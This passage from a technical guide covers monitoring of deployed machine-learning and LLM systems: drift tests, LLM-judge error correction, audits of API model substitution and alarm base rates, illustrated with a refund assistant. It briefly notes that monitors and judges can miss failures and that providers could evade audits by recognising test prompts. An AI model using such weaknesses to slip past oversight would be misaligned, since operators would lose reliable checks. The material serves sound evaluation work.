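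A fixed warning level for the PSI, such as 0.1, avoids this problem but can be far too lenient. On a normal day, the assistant refuses 600 of 20,000 refund requests, or 3%. Suppose a faulty update triples wrongful denials from 200 to 600, well above the tolerated rate. Refusals rise to 1,000, or 5% of requests. The PSI for the assistant's decisions is only 0.011, even though the rise is about ten times what chance would typically produce.

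The operator can deal with both problems by giving the drift statistic its own baseline. It could calculate the PSI for many pairs of normal days and find, say, that the PSI almost never exceeds 0.003. A value of 0.011 would then be a reason to investigate, whatever the customary level. The operator would still have to read some of the refusals to learn whether they were wrong.

### Drift and harm

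Drift and harm can occur separately, as the refund assistant illustrates:

| | Performance unharmed | Performance harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or outputs have changed | After Christmas, many more customers ask about gifts, and the assistant handles these questions well | After Christmas, many more customers ask about gifts, and the assistant wrongly demands the buyer's card number |
| Inputs and outputs look the same | An ordinary week | The company extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, and the assistant goes on refusing refunds on day 45 |

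The bottom right cell shows concept drift. Customers write the same messages and get the same replies, but some of the replies are now wrong. No comparison of inputs and outputs can detect this, however large the samples, until customers start to behave differently. The simplest protection is to notify the monitoring team automatically whenever somebody edits the refund policy.

The top row shows why a drift alarm alone is weak evidence of harm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sorts 14 shifts in data by how much they reduced the accuracy of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. It counts seven as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, the most that the paper attributes to chance. The largest fall was 83.5 points. In one of the seven benign shifts, accuracy rose by 9.5 points. A drift test that flagged all 14 would have a sensitivity of 100% for harm but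 also a false-positive rate of 100%, so its alarms would leave the probability of harm at 50%. A shift counted as benign can still matter, since a hospital might care a great deal about a four-point fall.

Whether a shift is harmful can also depend on the measure of performance. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe research on seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. This drift would have affected a doctor who treated every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, but not one who used only the ranking to decide whom to see first.

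Dolin and colleagues propose keeping the two matters apart by treating clinical monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests. One test asks whether the distribution of the data has changed at all:

H₀: p_before = p_now, against H₁: p_before ≠ p_now.

If it has, the operator runs the test for a drop in performance described earlier, and a further step looks for the patients affected. They want formal tests with known error rates because current practice relies on occasional manual checks, and only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. (The proposal covers models that make predictions, not chatbots.)

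The order of the tests matters because an operator who checked performance only after an alarm about the inputs would miss the change to a 60-day return period. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for concept drift, but it compares inputs together with their correct labels, which drift detection is meant to work without. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests for harm directly by checking whether the model's expected loss has risen too far above its level under normal conditions.

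### Detection rates on altered images

The best-known comparison of drift tests is by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered the images by adding noise, rotating them or removing some or all examples of one class, among other things, and counted how often each test noticed at the 5% level. These are the average detection rates over all the alterations:

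| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the output probabilities of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The first method is convenient because it reuses the outputs of a model that the operator already runs. However, detection rates varied widely around the averages. With 1,000 images, this method detected 96% of the large alterations and 40% of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images were altered, it detected 54% of alterations with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. It missed faint noise 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

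The averages also hide differences between the collections. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and got similar overall figures, which deviated by three to five percentage points on average. With 1,000 images, its tests detected every combined change of images and classes on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10.

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless drift. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The drift test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. They even found drift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers had treated as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which makes no practical difference.

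To separate harmful from harmless drift with few labels, they labelled only the new images that the old-versus-new classifier classified with the highest confidence, and checked how well the monitored model did on them. This required labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 of the images in the sample. The refund assistant's operator could do the same with the 50 conversations least like last month's. The failure rate among those 50 would not apply to the rest of the traffic, but it would show whether the assistant has problems with the new kind of request.

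### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real rather than simulated change in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group from 2016 to 2020, and a classifier for 14 findings such as pneumonia. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, using MMD on a combination of compressed images and classifier outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. Over the same months, the classifier's AUROC (the probability that it gives a random patient with a finding a higher score than a random patient without it) hardly changed.

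The stable AUROC is only limited evidence that the classifier was still working well. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise the new disease would not in itself have lowered the score. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also make such automatic labels unreliable.

They then simulated changes in the mix of patients, with 4,000 images per sample. The test detected the change when they replaced 5% of one sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 they had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference, so a hospital can't assume its test is equally sensitive to changes in all groups of patients. To detect an excess of men, they had to replace 40% of the sample. With only 500 images per sample, the test didn't detect the excess even at 50%.

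A large hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found that detection generally improved with larger samples, in this case of aerial and satellite images, although one method did well even with the smallest samples. The paper measured how quickly each test runs but not how long it takes to collect the images, which would be nearly all of the delay in a small hospital.

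Drift detection can be useful even to an operator who has labels. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that evaluates a fixed mix of patients every month while the real mix changes. The refund company could make the same mistake. Suppose its reviewers label 99 English conversations for every Polish one, and the assistant wrongly denies a refund in 0.2% of the English and 5% of the Polish. The labels give an overall failure rate of 0.25%. If the company expands in Poland and the Polish share grows to 10%, the true rate becomes

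0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%,

but the reviewers' figure stays at 0.25%. A drift test on the language of the requests would reveal that the sample is out of date.

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives a more favourable clinical assessment. This simulation study, which drew on a collection of 186,266 retinal images from 44,135 patients, concludes that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts, but recommends trying them on past shifts from a real deployed system before using them live.

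### Drift that cannot do harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed drift that was certain to be harmless. Their X-ray classifiers first turn an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h. The last layer then calculates the outputs as

z = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Since there are far fewer outputs than numbers in h, it is possible to find changes δ that cancel out, so that Wδ = 0 and W(h + δ) + b = z. The researchers made six changes of this kind to the internal numbers for 2,000 X-rays. An MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers raised the alarm all six times, although no output had moved by more than a rounding error. The same test on the outputs never did.

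They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and compared samples of 200. The test on the internal numbers detected 97% of the alterations and the test on the outputs detected 52%. Both had false-positive rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images. The researchers measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what turned out to be true. But the size of the drift in the internal numbers predicted the damage to this score no better than a simple average did. Using the change in the average output probability reduced the prediction error from 0.0148 to 0.0068.

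Operators should watch more than the outputs. When the researchers measured harm by the loss of AUROC, drift in the internal numbers predicted it best, and the change in output probability did worse than the simple average. In a follow-up, they deliberately shifted the outputs of two other networks. The test on the outputs flagged all four of the larger shifts, which had worsened the Brier score, while the test on the internal numbers flagged none.

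The alterations were artificial, and both original classifiers missed the quality standard the researchers had set in advance. The two networks in the follow-up were better, and the harmless changes again triggered only the test on the internal numbers.

### Drift in text

The same tests work on text once the operator has turned it into numbers. Some useful measures are simple, such as message length, language or the share of replies that refuse a refund. To compare content, the operator can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator could embed 1,000 requests from each of two weeks and compare the two sets with MMD or a classifier.

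The distance between two embeddings may not reflect how much the difference between the texts matters. "We have approved your refund" and "We have not approved your refund" share almost all their words and may have very similar embeddings. But a new range of garden furniture would change the embeddings of thousands of requests that the assistant handles well. The operator should therefore track the assistant's decisions separately. The operator must also use the same version of the embedding model for both samples, since a new version can change the numbers for every text, which would look like large drift.

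All the detection rates above are for images. Rabanser and colleagues left language for future work, and Kore and colleagues also call for tests on text. To find out how many conversations a test needs, an operator will have to try it on their own data, for example by mixing 5% gift returns into an ordinary week's conversations.

### Comparing a hosted model with a reference

If the assistant's replies change, the cause may be the customers' prompts or the model. An operator can rule out the prompts by sending the same ones each time and comparing the replies. The check described earlier, which tracks the probabilities of the first word in reply to the letter "x", does this for changes over time. A related problem is whether a provider serves the model it advertises. To save money, the provider might "quantize" the model (store its numbers less precisely), fine-tune it or replace it.

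Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this with Llama, a family of Meta models that anyone can download, so they could run the original themselves as a reference. They asked both models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, collected an average of ten replies per passage from each, and compared the two sets with MMD. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, because long replies are almost never identical. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

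In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine companies. To be fair to the providers, they accepted either of two common levels of precision as genuine, but they still flagged 11 endpoints. Each audit cost under a dollar. One company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider learned of the research before publication.

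An endpoint can be flagged without being worse. On programming problems, where a computer can check the answers, the distance between two models explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. In several cases, two models gave very different replies but had about the same accuracy, often because both failed nearly every problem in different ways.

Later tests are designed for providers that may try to cheat. Such a provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise the test prompts and answer those with the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore aims to use as few prompts as possible, make them look like ordinary traffic, and request only one reply to each. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address false alarms, because honest providers run the same model in many legitimate ways and a test shouldn't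 flag them for it. Their test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest endpoints they tried. It could also detect a provider that replaced the model in 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests costing only cents in total.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave replies that differed statistically from those of the official versions. The paper cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. In Gao and colleagues' results, one company's Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia passages but failed with programming problems and with general instructions. The refund assistant's operator should therefore test with refund requests. If nobody outside the provider can download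 the model, the operator also has to save a set of replies while the assistant is known to be working well, because it can't produce that reference later.

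## Estimating failure rates when correct answers are missing

A drift test can detect a change in the refund assistant's replies, but the specification limits the failure rate, allowing wrongful denials in at most 0.4% of conversations. Calculating that rate requires labels, which often arrive late or not at all.

### Late, partial and erased labels

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of labels that arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and a lender learns of a default months after it made the loan. One of the paper's data sets comes from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. The model scores each subscription seven days before it expires, and a customer counts as lost after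 another 30 days without renewing. If the model starts failing on 1 March, the first labels that could reveal the failure arrive on 7 April.

Other labels never become available. For example, a lender can't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The refund company doesn't have this problem, because a reviewer can look up the correct answer to a refund request on the day of the conversation. But labelling every conversation, at three minutes each, would take 5,000 hours a day.

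Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was correct. If a hospital's software warns that a patient is likely to go into septic shock, and the patient stays well after a doctor gives antibiotics, the record looks the same whether the treatment worked or the warning was false. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) studied what people can still learn from monitoring in this situation.

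The simplest solution is to judge the software only on untreated patients, but the measured error rate can then change with how many patients doctors treat. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. Without treatment, half of these would go into shock, as would 5% of the other 900. The software is then wrong about 95 patients (50 false warnings and 45 missed cases), or 9.5%. If doctors treat half of the high-risk patients, 950 untreated patients remain, and the software is wrong about 70 of them, or 7.4%. Once doctors trust the software enough to treat 90% of the high-risk patients, it is wrong about 50 of the 910 untreated patients, or 5.5%, so the measured error rate has fallen by a quarter from 7.4% although the software is the same.

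Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing only patients with the same predicted risk. If half of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% go into shock, the prediction is sound, however many others the doctors treated. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill. It also works if doctors pick out the sickest patients, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose only 30% of the untreated patients in this group go into shock, because doctors spot and treat the worst cases. If that share later rises to 40%, the true risk in the group has also risen by ten percentage points.

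The bias may not stay constant, because doctors who suspect that the software is getting worse may rely more on their own judgement. In the worst simulation, this change in behaviour coincided with the software's decline, and the monitor's power to detect it dropped by 30%. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the software's decline was concentrated among the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting doctors, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients where this is ethical.

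The refund company would erase labels in the same way if it sent doubtful refusals to human staff before the customer saw them. The staff would grant the refunds that were due, and those failures would not be counted. But unlike a hospital, the company can save the assistant's draft refusal and have a reviewer label it.

### Confidence and disagreement as evidence of accuracy

Several methods estimate accuracy from the system's own outputs. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If a classifier gives three answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its expected accuracy on them is

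(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 77%.

This estimate requires the classifier to be calibrated on the current data, which means that answers given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. The kidney-injury models described by Guan and colleagues lost their calibration over nine years, so their average confidence would have become a misleading guide to their accuracy. Guan and colleagues also note that a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate may underestimate the risk at a hospital where the rate is 20%.

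*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a method that needs only a weaker link between confidence and correctness. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 labelled cases right. The analyst finds the confidence threshold that has exactly 100 cases below it, for example 0.62. The number of cases below the threshold has to match the number of mistakes, but they needn't be the same cases. If 150 of 1,000 unlabelled cases from this month fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The method assumes that the number of cases below the same threshold still matches the number of mistakes in the new data.

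Another method is to train two models on the same data, with different random settings, and use the share of cases on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This requires twice as much training and assumes a form of calibration on the new data. It fails when both models make the same mistakes. For example, if two versions of the refund assistant had both learned the old 30-day return period, they would give the same wrong answer about a return on day 45.

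Disagreement between two sets of answers gives a lower limit on the error rate, without the answer key or any assumption about the data. If two answers to a question with one correct answer differ, at least one is wrong. Guan and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and changed its answer to 25.5% of the questions. Its error rate, averaged over the two attempts, must therefore have been at least 12.75%, and could have been far higher.

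Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images and short texts for which they had the correct answers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.

| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
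| Living things, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its estimate was still off by 14.5 points on subtypes absent from the classifier's training data. All the methods did worst on new kinds of cases, which is when an operator most needs an estimate. The methods are also awkward to apply to a chatbot, because its reply has no single probability of being correct. The refund company would first have to reduce each reply to a decision, such as refund or refuse.

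### Why unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy

Estimating failure rates without correct answers for the new inputs always requires assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled data are enough to calculate a classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input. Without restrictions on the classifier or the shift, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Their proof includes a pair of shifts that produce identical unlabelled data but different error rates.

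A simple example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients at a clinic, 250 have flu. Of those with flu, 200 cough, and so do 150 of the others. A crude program diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs, so it classifies 800 patients correctly (the 200 with both flu and a cough, and the 600 with neither). A month later, 500 of 1,000 patients cough. How accurate is the program now?

- There may be a flu epidemic. If 500 patients have flu and people with and without it cough as often as before, the program is right about 800 patients, or 80%.
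- A neighbouring clinic may be sending over its coughing patients. If a cough is as likely as before to mean flu, the program is right about 747 patients, or 75%.
- Smoke from a forest fire may be making healthy people cough. If 250 patients have flu, as before, but 300 of the others now cough, the program is right about 650 patients, or 65%.

In each case, the program sees 500 coughing patients and gives the same diagnoses. The doctor can't work out from its records which accuracy is correct, but might be able to by looking out of the window. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on knowledge from outside the data. The operator should write down its assumptions and check the estimates against true labels when they arrive.

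### Recreating a known change on old data

Leest and colleagues build this outside knowledge into their method, counterfactual model testing. They distinguish a change in the population from a fault in how the company records it. The streaming service's model may receive low activity figures because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also receive them because of a failed join, in which the software can't match users to their listening records and enters zero activity for people who listen all day.

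Existing methods usually assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones, which is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each current case to an old one and borrows its label, which suits a recording fault. The researchers tried both on the streaming data. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who really leave with the share of leavers that the model flags. These are the average errors in the estimated score:

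| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join hid the activity of half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When an analyst used the method for the wrong kind of change, the estimate was less accurate than one that assumed nothing had changed. Neither method did better than that assumption when both changes happened together.

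Counterfactual testing recreates current data faults and population changes on old data whose labels have already arrived. If the age field is now missing for 60% of users, the analyst blanks it for 60% of the old users and fills the gaps as the live software does. The analyst then reweights the old users to match the current population, using only fields that the fault hasn't affected. To estimate current performance, the analyst runs the model on the altered data and scores it against the old labels. A second run with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

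The researchers tested this on 15 prediction tasks with simulated faults, and it usually had the smallest error. On the streaming data with missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. For the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values, assuming no change had a slightly smaller error (2.9 points compared with 3.4).

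The researchers also followed the streaming model through twelve weeks with five overlapping simulated faults. In week 6, the largest visible fault was that profiles were missing for a substantial share of users, but restoring them would have helped little. A faulty list of payment methods did more damage. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and performance would have fallen even without the simulated faults. Counterfactual testing missed this decline because it can recreate only changes that somebody has noticed.

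The researchers introduced the faults themselves and assumed the operator had identified them correctly. When four faults occurred at once and the method accounted for only some of them, its errors grew with the number of faults it left out. The researchers did not test what happens when the operator identifies the wrong fault, or whether real companies keep good enough records to use the method.

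The refund company could use this method after discovering that the assistant isn't receiving the purchase date for 10% of requests. The company would take last month's labelled requests, remove the date from a tenth of them, run the requests through the assistant again and have reviewers check the new replies against the known correct answers. If the refund policy had changed since then, the company would have to correct the old labels first.

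### LLM judges as substitute labels

An operator can have a language model produce new labels instead of inferring accuracy from old ones. An LLM judge for the refund assistant needs written criteria, such as the specification of the target behaviour and examples of borderline cases. It also needs the evidence that a human reviewer would use, including the order record and the refund policy. If the customer says that she bought the jacket 20 days ago and the assistant replies that it was 45, the transcript alone doesn't show which is correct.

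The operator then decides which conversations to grade. Grading all 100,000 gives the most information, but grading a random sample is cheaper. For each graded conversation, the judge decides whether the assistant wrongly denied a refund, and preferably cites the policy clause it relied on so that a reviewer can check the reasoning quickly.

LLM judges have several known biases. They may give higher ratings to the first of two answers, the longer answer, or text by a model like themselves. Judging one conversation at a time removes the order bias but not the others. A judge may rate a long, courteous refusal that quotes the policy as correct even if the quoted clause doesn't apply. If the judge and the assistant run on the same model, they may misread the same clause, just as two similar classifiers may agree on a wrong answer.

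A judge can also miss most of what it is supposed to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined LLM judges for agents that carry out customer transactions in multi-turn conversations, and found that judge recall (sensitivity) was about 20%. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. According to Naveed and colleagues, evidence about how well generative AI monitoring works comes mostly from vendors and other unreviewed sources, so an operator can't assume that its own judge does better.

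### From flags to failures

Even a good judge's flag rate can differ greatly from the true failure rate. Suppose the refund assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On a normal day, it flags 160 of the 200 wrongful denials and 998 of the 99,800 other conversations, for a total of 1,158. Reporting a failure rate of 1.158% would overstate the true rate of 0.2% nearly sixfold.

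Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the share of conversations that the judge flags. Flags come from real failures and from harmless cases, so

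p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f),

or, in words, true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). On a normal day,

θ = (1.158% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.2%.

If the failure rate doubles, the judge flags 1,316 conversations and the formula correctly gives 0.4%. But the number of flags can rise by almost the same amount if the judge changes and the assistant doesn't.

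| Situation | Wrongful denials | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 200 | 160 | 998 | 1,158 | 14% |
| Failures double | 400 | 320 | 996 | 1,316 | 24% |
| The judge's false-positive rate rises to 1.16% | 200 | 160 | 1,158 | 1,318 | 12% |
| Failures double and the judge's sensitivity halves | 400 | 160 | 996 | 1,156 | 14% |

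In the third row, an operator who still used the old false-positive rate of 1% would calculate that failures had doubled. This happens if the judge wrongly flags only one extra harmless conversation in about 600, perhaps because its provider has updated it, someone has reworded the criteria, or customers have started to ask about products it tends to misjudge.

Reviewers can distinguish the second row from the third by reading 200 randomly chosen flags, which takes ten hours. They would expect to find about 49 real failures if the assistant had got worse and about 24 if the judge had. Reading flags doesn't help with the last row, which looks almost like a normal day. There the judge misses 240 wrongful denials, spread among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations. The operator can discover this only by retesting the judge's sensitivity, for example on known failures.

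Planned changes to the judge are easier to handle. The operator can run the old and new versions on the same conversations for one day and have reviewers read only those where the two disagree. If the only difference is the rise from 1% to 1.16%, that is about 160 conversations, or eight hours of work. The operator must still have access to the old version, so it is worth using a judge whose version the provider keeps fixed.

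### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The calculation so far assumes that the operator knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, the operator estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that reviewers and the judge have both labelled. If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 harmless conversations, the estimated false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 1,158 flags a day, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.8%, twice what the company tolerates. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require reviewers to label about 40,000 harmless conversations, which would take 2,000 hours.

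The sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the normal day's estimate would be 0.23% or 0.18%. The false-positive rate matters more because it applies to 99.8% of the conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for dividing the calibration labels between positive and negative cases to shorten that interval. For rare failures, the operator should generally use most of the labels on harmless conversations.

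*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, s − f, is small, as it is with a weak judge. With a sensitivity of 20%, the refund company would divide by 0.19 instead of 0.79, so any error in the false-positive rate would affect the result about four times as much. If the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number of failures. For the batch with 23 confirmed defects and no flags, the result is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a flagged rate of 0% sets no limit on the true failure rate unless humans have also checked some cases.

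*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction carefully. A judge decided whether two points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated the uncertainty in the corrected rates by resampling both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, and they set any negative estimate to zero. This calibration set would be far too small for the refund assistant, because three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study also had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

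A judge can score perfectly on a small calibration set and still make errors. If it catches all 20 of 20 known failures, its true sensitivity could still be 85%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates when comparing two test conditions. The resulting interval for the corrected difference contained zero, so the data didn't show that the conditions differed.

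Calibrating a judge once and using it for several models saves labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this is valid only if the judge makes the same errors at the same rates on each model's outputs. For example, the refund assistant's next version may write more persuasive refusals, and the judge may miss more of them.

### Combining many machine labels with a few true ones

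The operator can avoid relying on an old calibration by labelling a few conversations every week and using them to correct that week's machine labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, published in February 2026, turns this idea into a monitor. In terms of the refund assistant, the estimate is

failure rate = rate among the reviewers' labels + η × (judge's flagged rate on unlabelled conversations − judge's flagged rate on the labelled ones).

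The number η sets the weight given to the judge's labels. If it is 0, the estimate uses only the reviewers' labels. Suppose η = 1, reviewers find 10 wrongful denials in 5,000 conversations (0.2%), and the judge flags 1.16% of both the labelled and the unlabelled conversations. The estimate is then 0.2%. If the judge's false-positive rate rises, it flags more conversations in both groups, and the increases cancel out. The same change made the Rogan-Gladen estimate wrong, but it causes no systematic error here because the reviewers' labels come from the same period as the judge's.

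The judge reduces chance variation in the estimate, but for rare failures the reduction may be small. With reviewers' labels alone, the refund assistant's estimate is typically off by 0.063 percentage points. Giving full weight to the judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate increases the typical error to 0.148 points, because the judge raises many false flags. The best weight, about 0.13, reduces the error only to 0.060 points, as if reviewers had labelled about 12% more conversations. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would help as much as nearly doubling the number of labels. The paper gives a formula for the best weight, which the monitor estimates from recent data as it runs.

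The monitor compares the average failure rate since monitoring began with a limit, which is the normal rate plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the limit. The lower estimate is sequential, so it stays valid however often the operator looks at it. The paper proves that if the true average never exceeds the limit, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the operator chooses. The proof doesn't require an accurate judge or any particular kind of drift.

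In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. One test monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, on multiple-choice and similar questions. From step 200, the researchers added questions that it couldn't answer, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and one that used only the true labels did so at about step 530. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor that used no true labels gave no alarm during the image test.

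How much time the method saved depended on the model that supplied the machine labels.

| Source of the machine labels | Alarm with a fixed weight of 1 | Alarm with an adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

With the smallest model and a fixed weight, the alarm came at about the same time as with true labels alone. Even in the best case, the alarm came 170 steps after the error passed the limit. The researchers also allowed a fairly high chance of a false alarm, 25% over the whole run, and allowing a lower chance would have delayed the alarms further.

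The method needs some true labels at every step, so it is of little use to the streaming service, whose labels are 37 days old when they arrive. It also reacts slowly to a failure that begins after a long good period, because it tracks the average since the start. If the refund assistant wrongly denied refunds in 0.2% of conversations for 50 weeks and then in 0.5%, the average would take another 100 weeks to reach the tolerated 0.4%. An operator who wants to catch such a failure sooner has to restart the average regularly, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

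## Setting alarms for rare failures

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when the failure it looks for is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through an example for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A small installation records a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Suppose the software flags all 20, along with one in 100,000 of the harmless entries. That adds about 10 false flags, so two thirds of the flags are correct. If it flags one in 1,000 of the harmless entries instead, only about 2% are correct.

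Sensitivity matters much less, as it did for the corrected failure rate. Lowering it from 100% to 70% in the first case reduces the share of flags that are correct only from 66% to 58%.

The refund assistant's LLM judge (80% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate) has the same problem. The table shows how its flags change as wrongful denials become rarer, assuming a reviewer takes three minutes per flag.

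| Wrongful denials a day | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewing time per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 998 | 14% | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.2 hours |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 0.16% | 31 hours |

With 200 wrongful denials a day, a judge that caught all of them would raise the share of correct flags only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 24%. A second, more careful check of the flagged conversations can do better. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, 144 correct and about 100 false flags remain, so 59% are correct. But it also misses another 16 failures, and it works only if it doesn't repeat the judge's mistakes.

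Rarity also makes unflagged cases look reassuring. A judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of conversations.

### Flags on cases and alarms on rates

When a single conversation is flagged, somebody needs to read it and perhaps pay the refund, whereas an alarm on the rate of flagged conversations means engineers need to look for a fault in the system. That alarm can still be good when most of the flags are wrong about individual customers.

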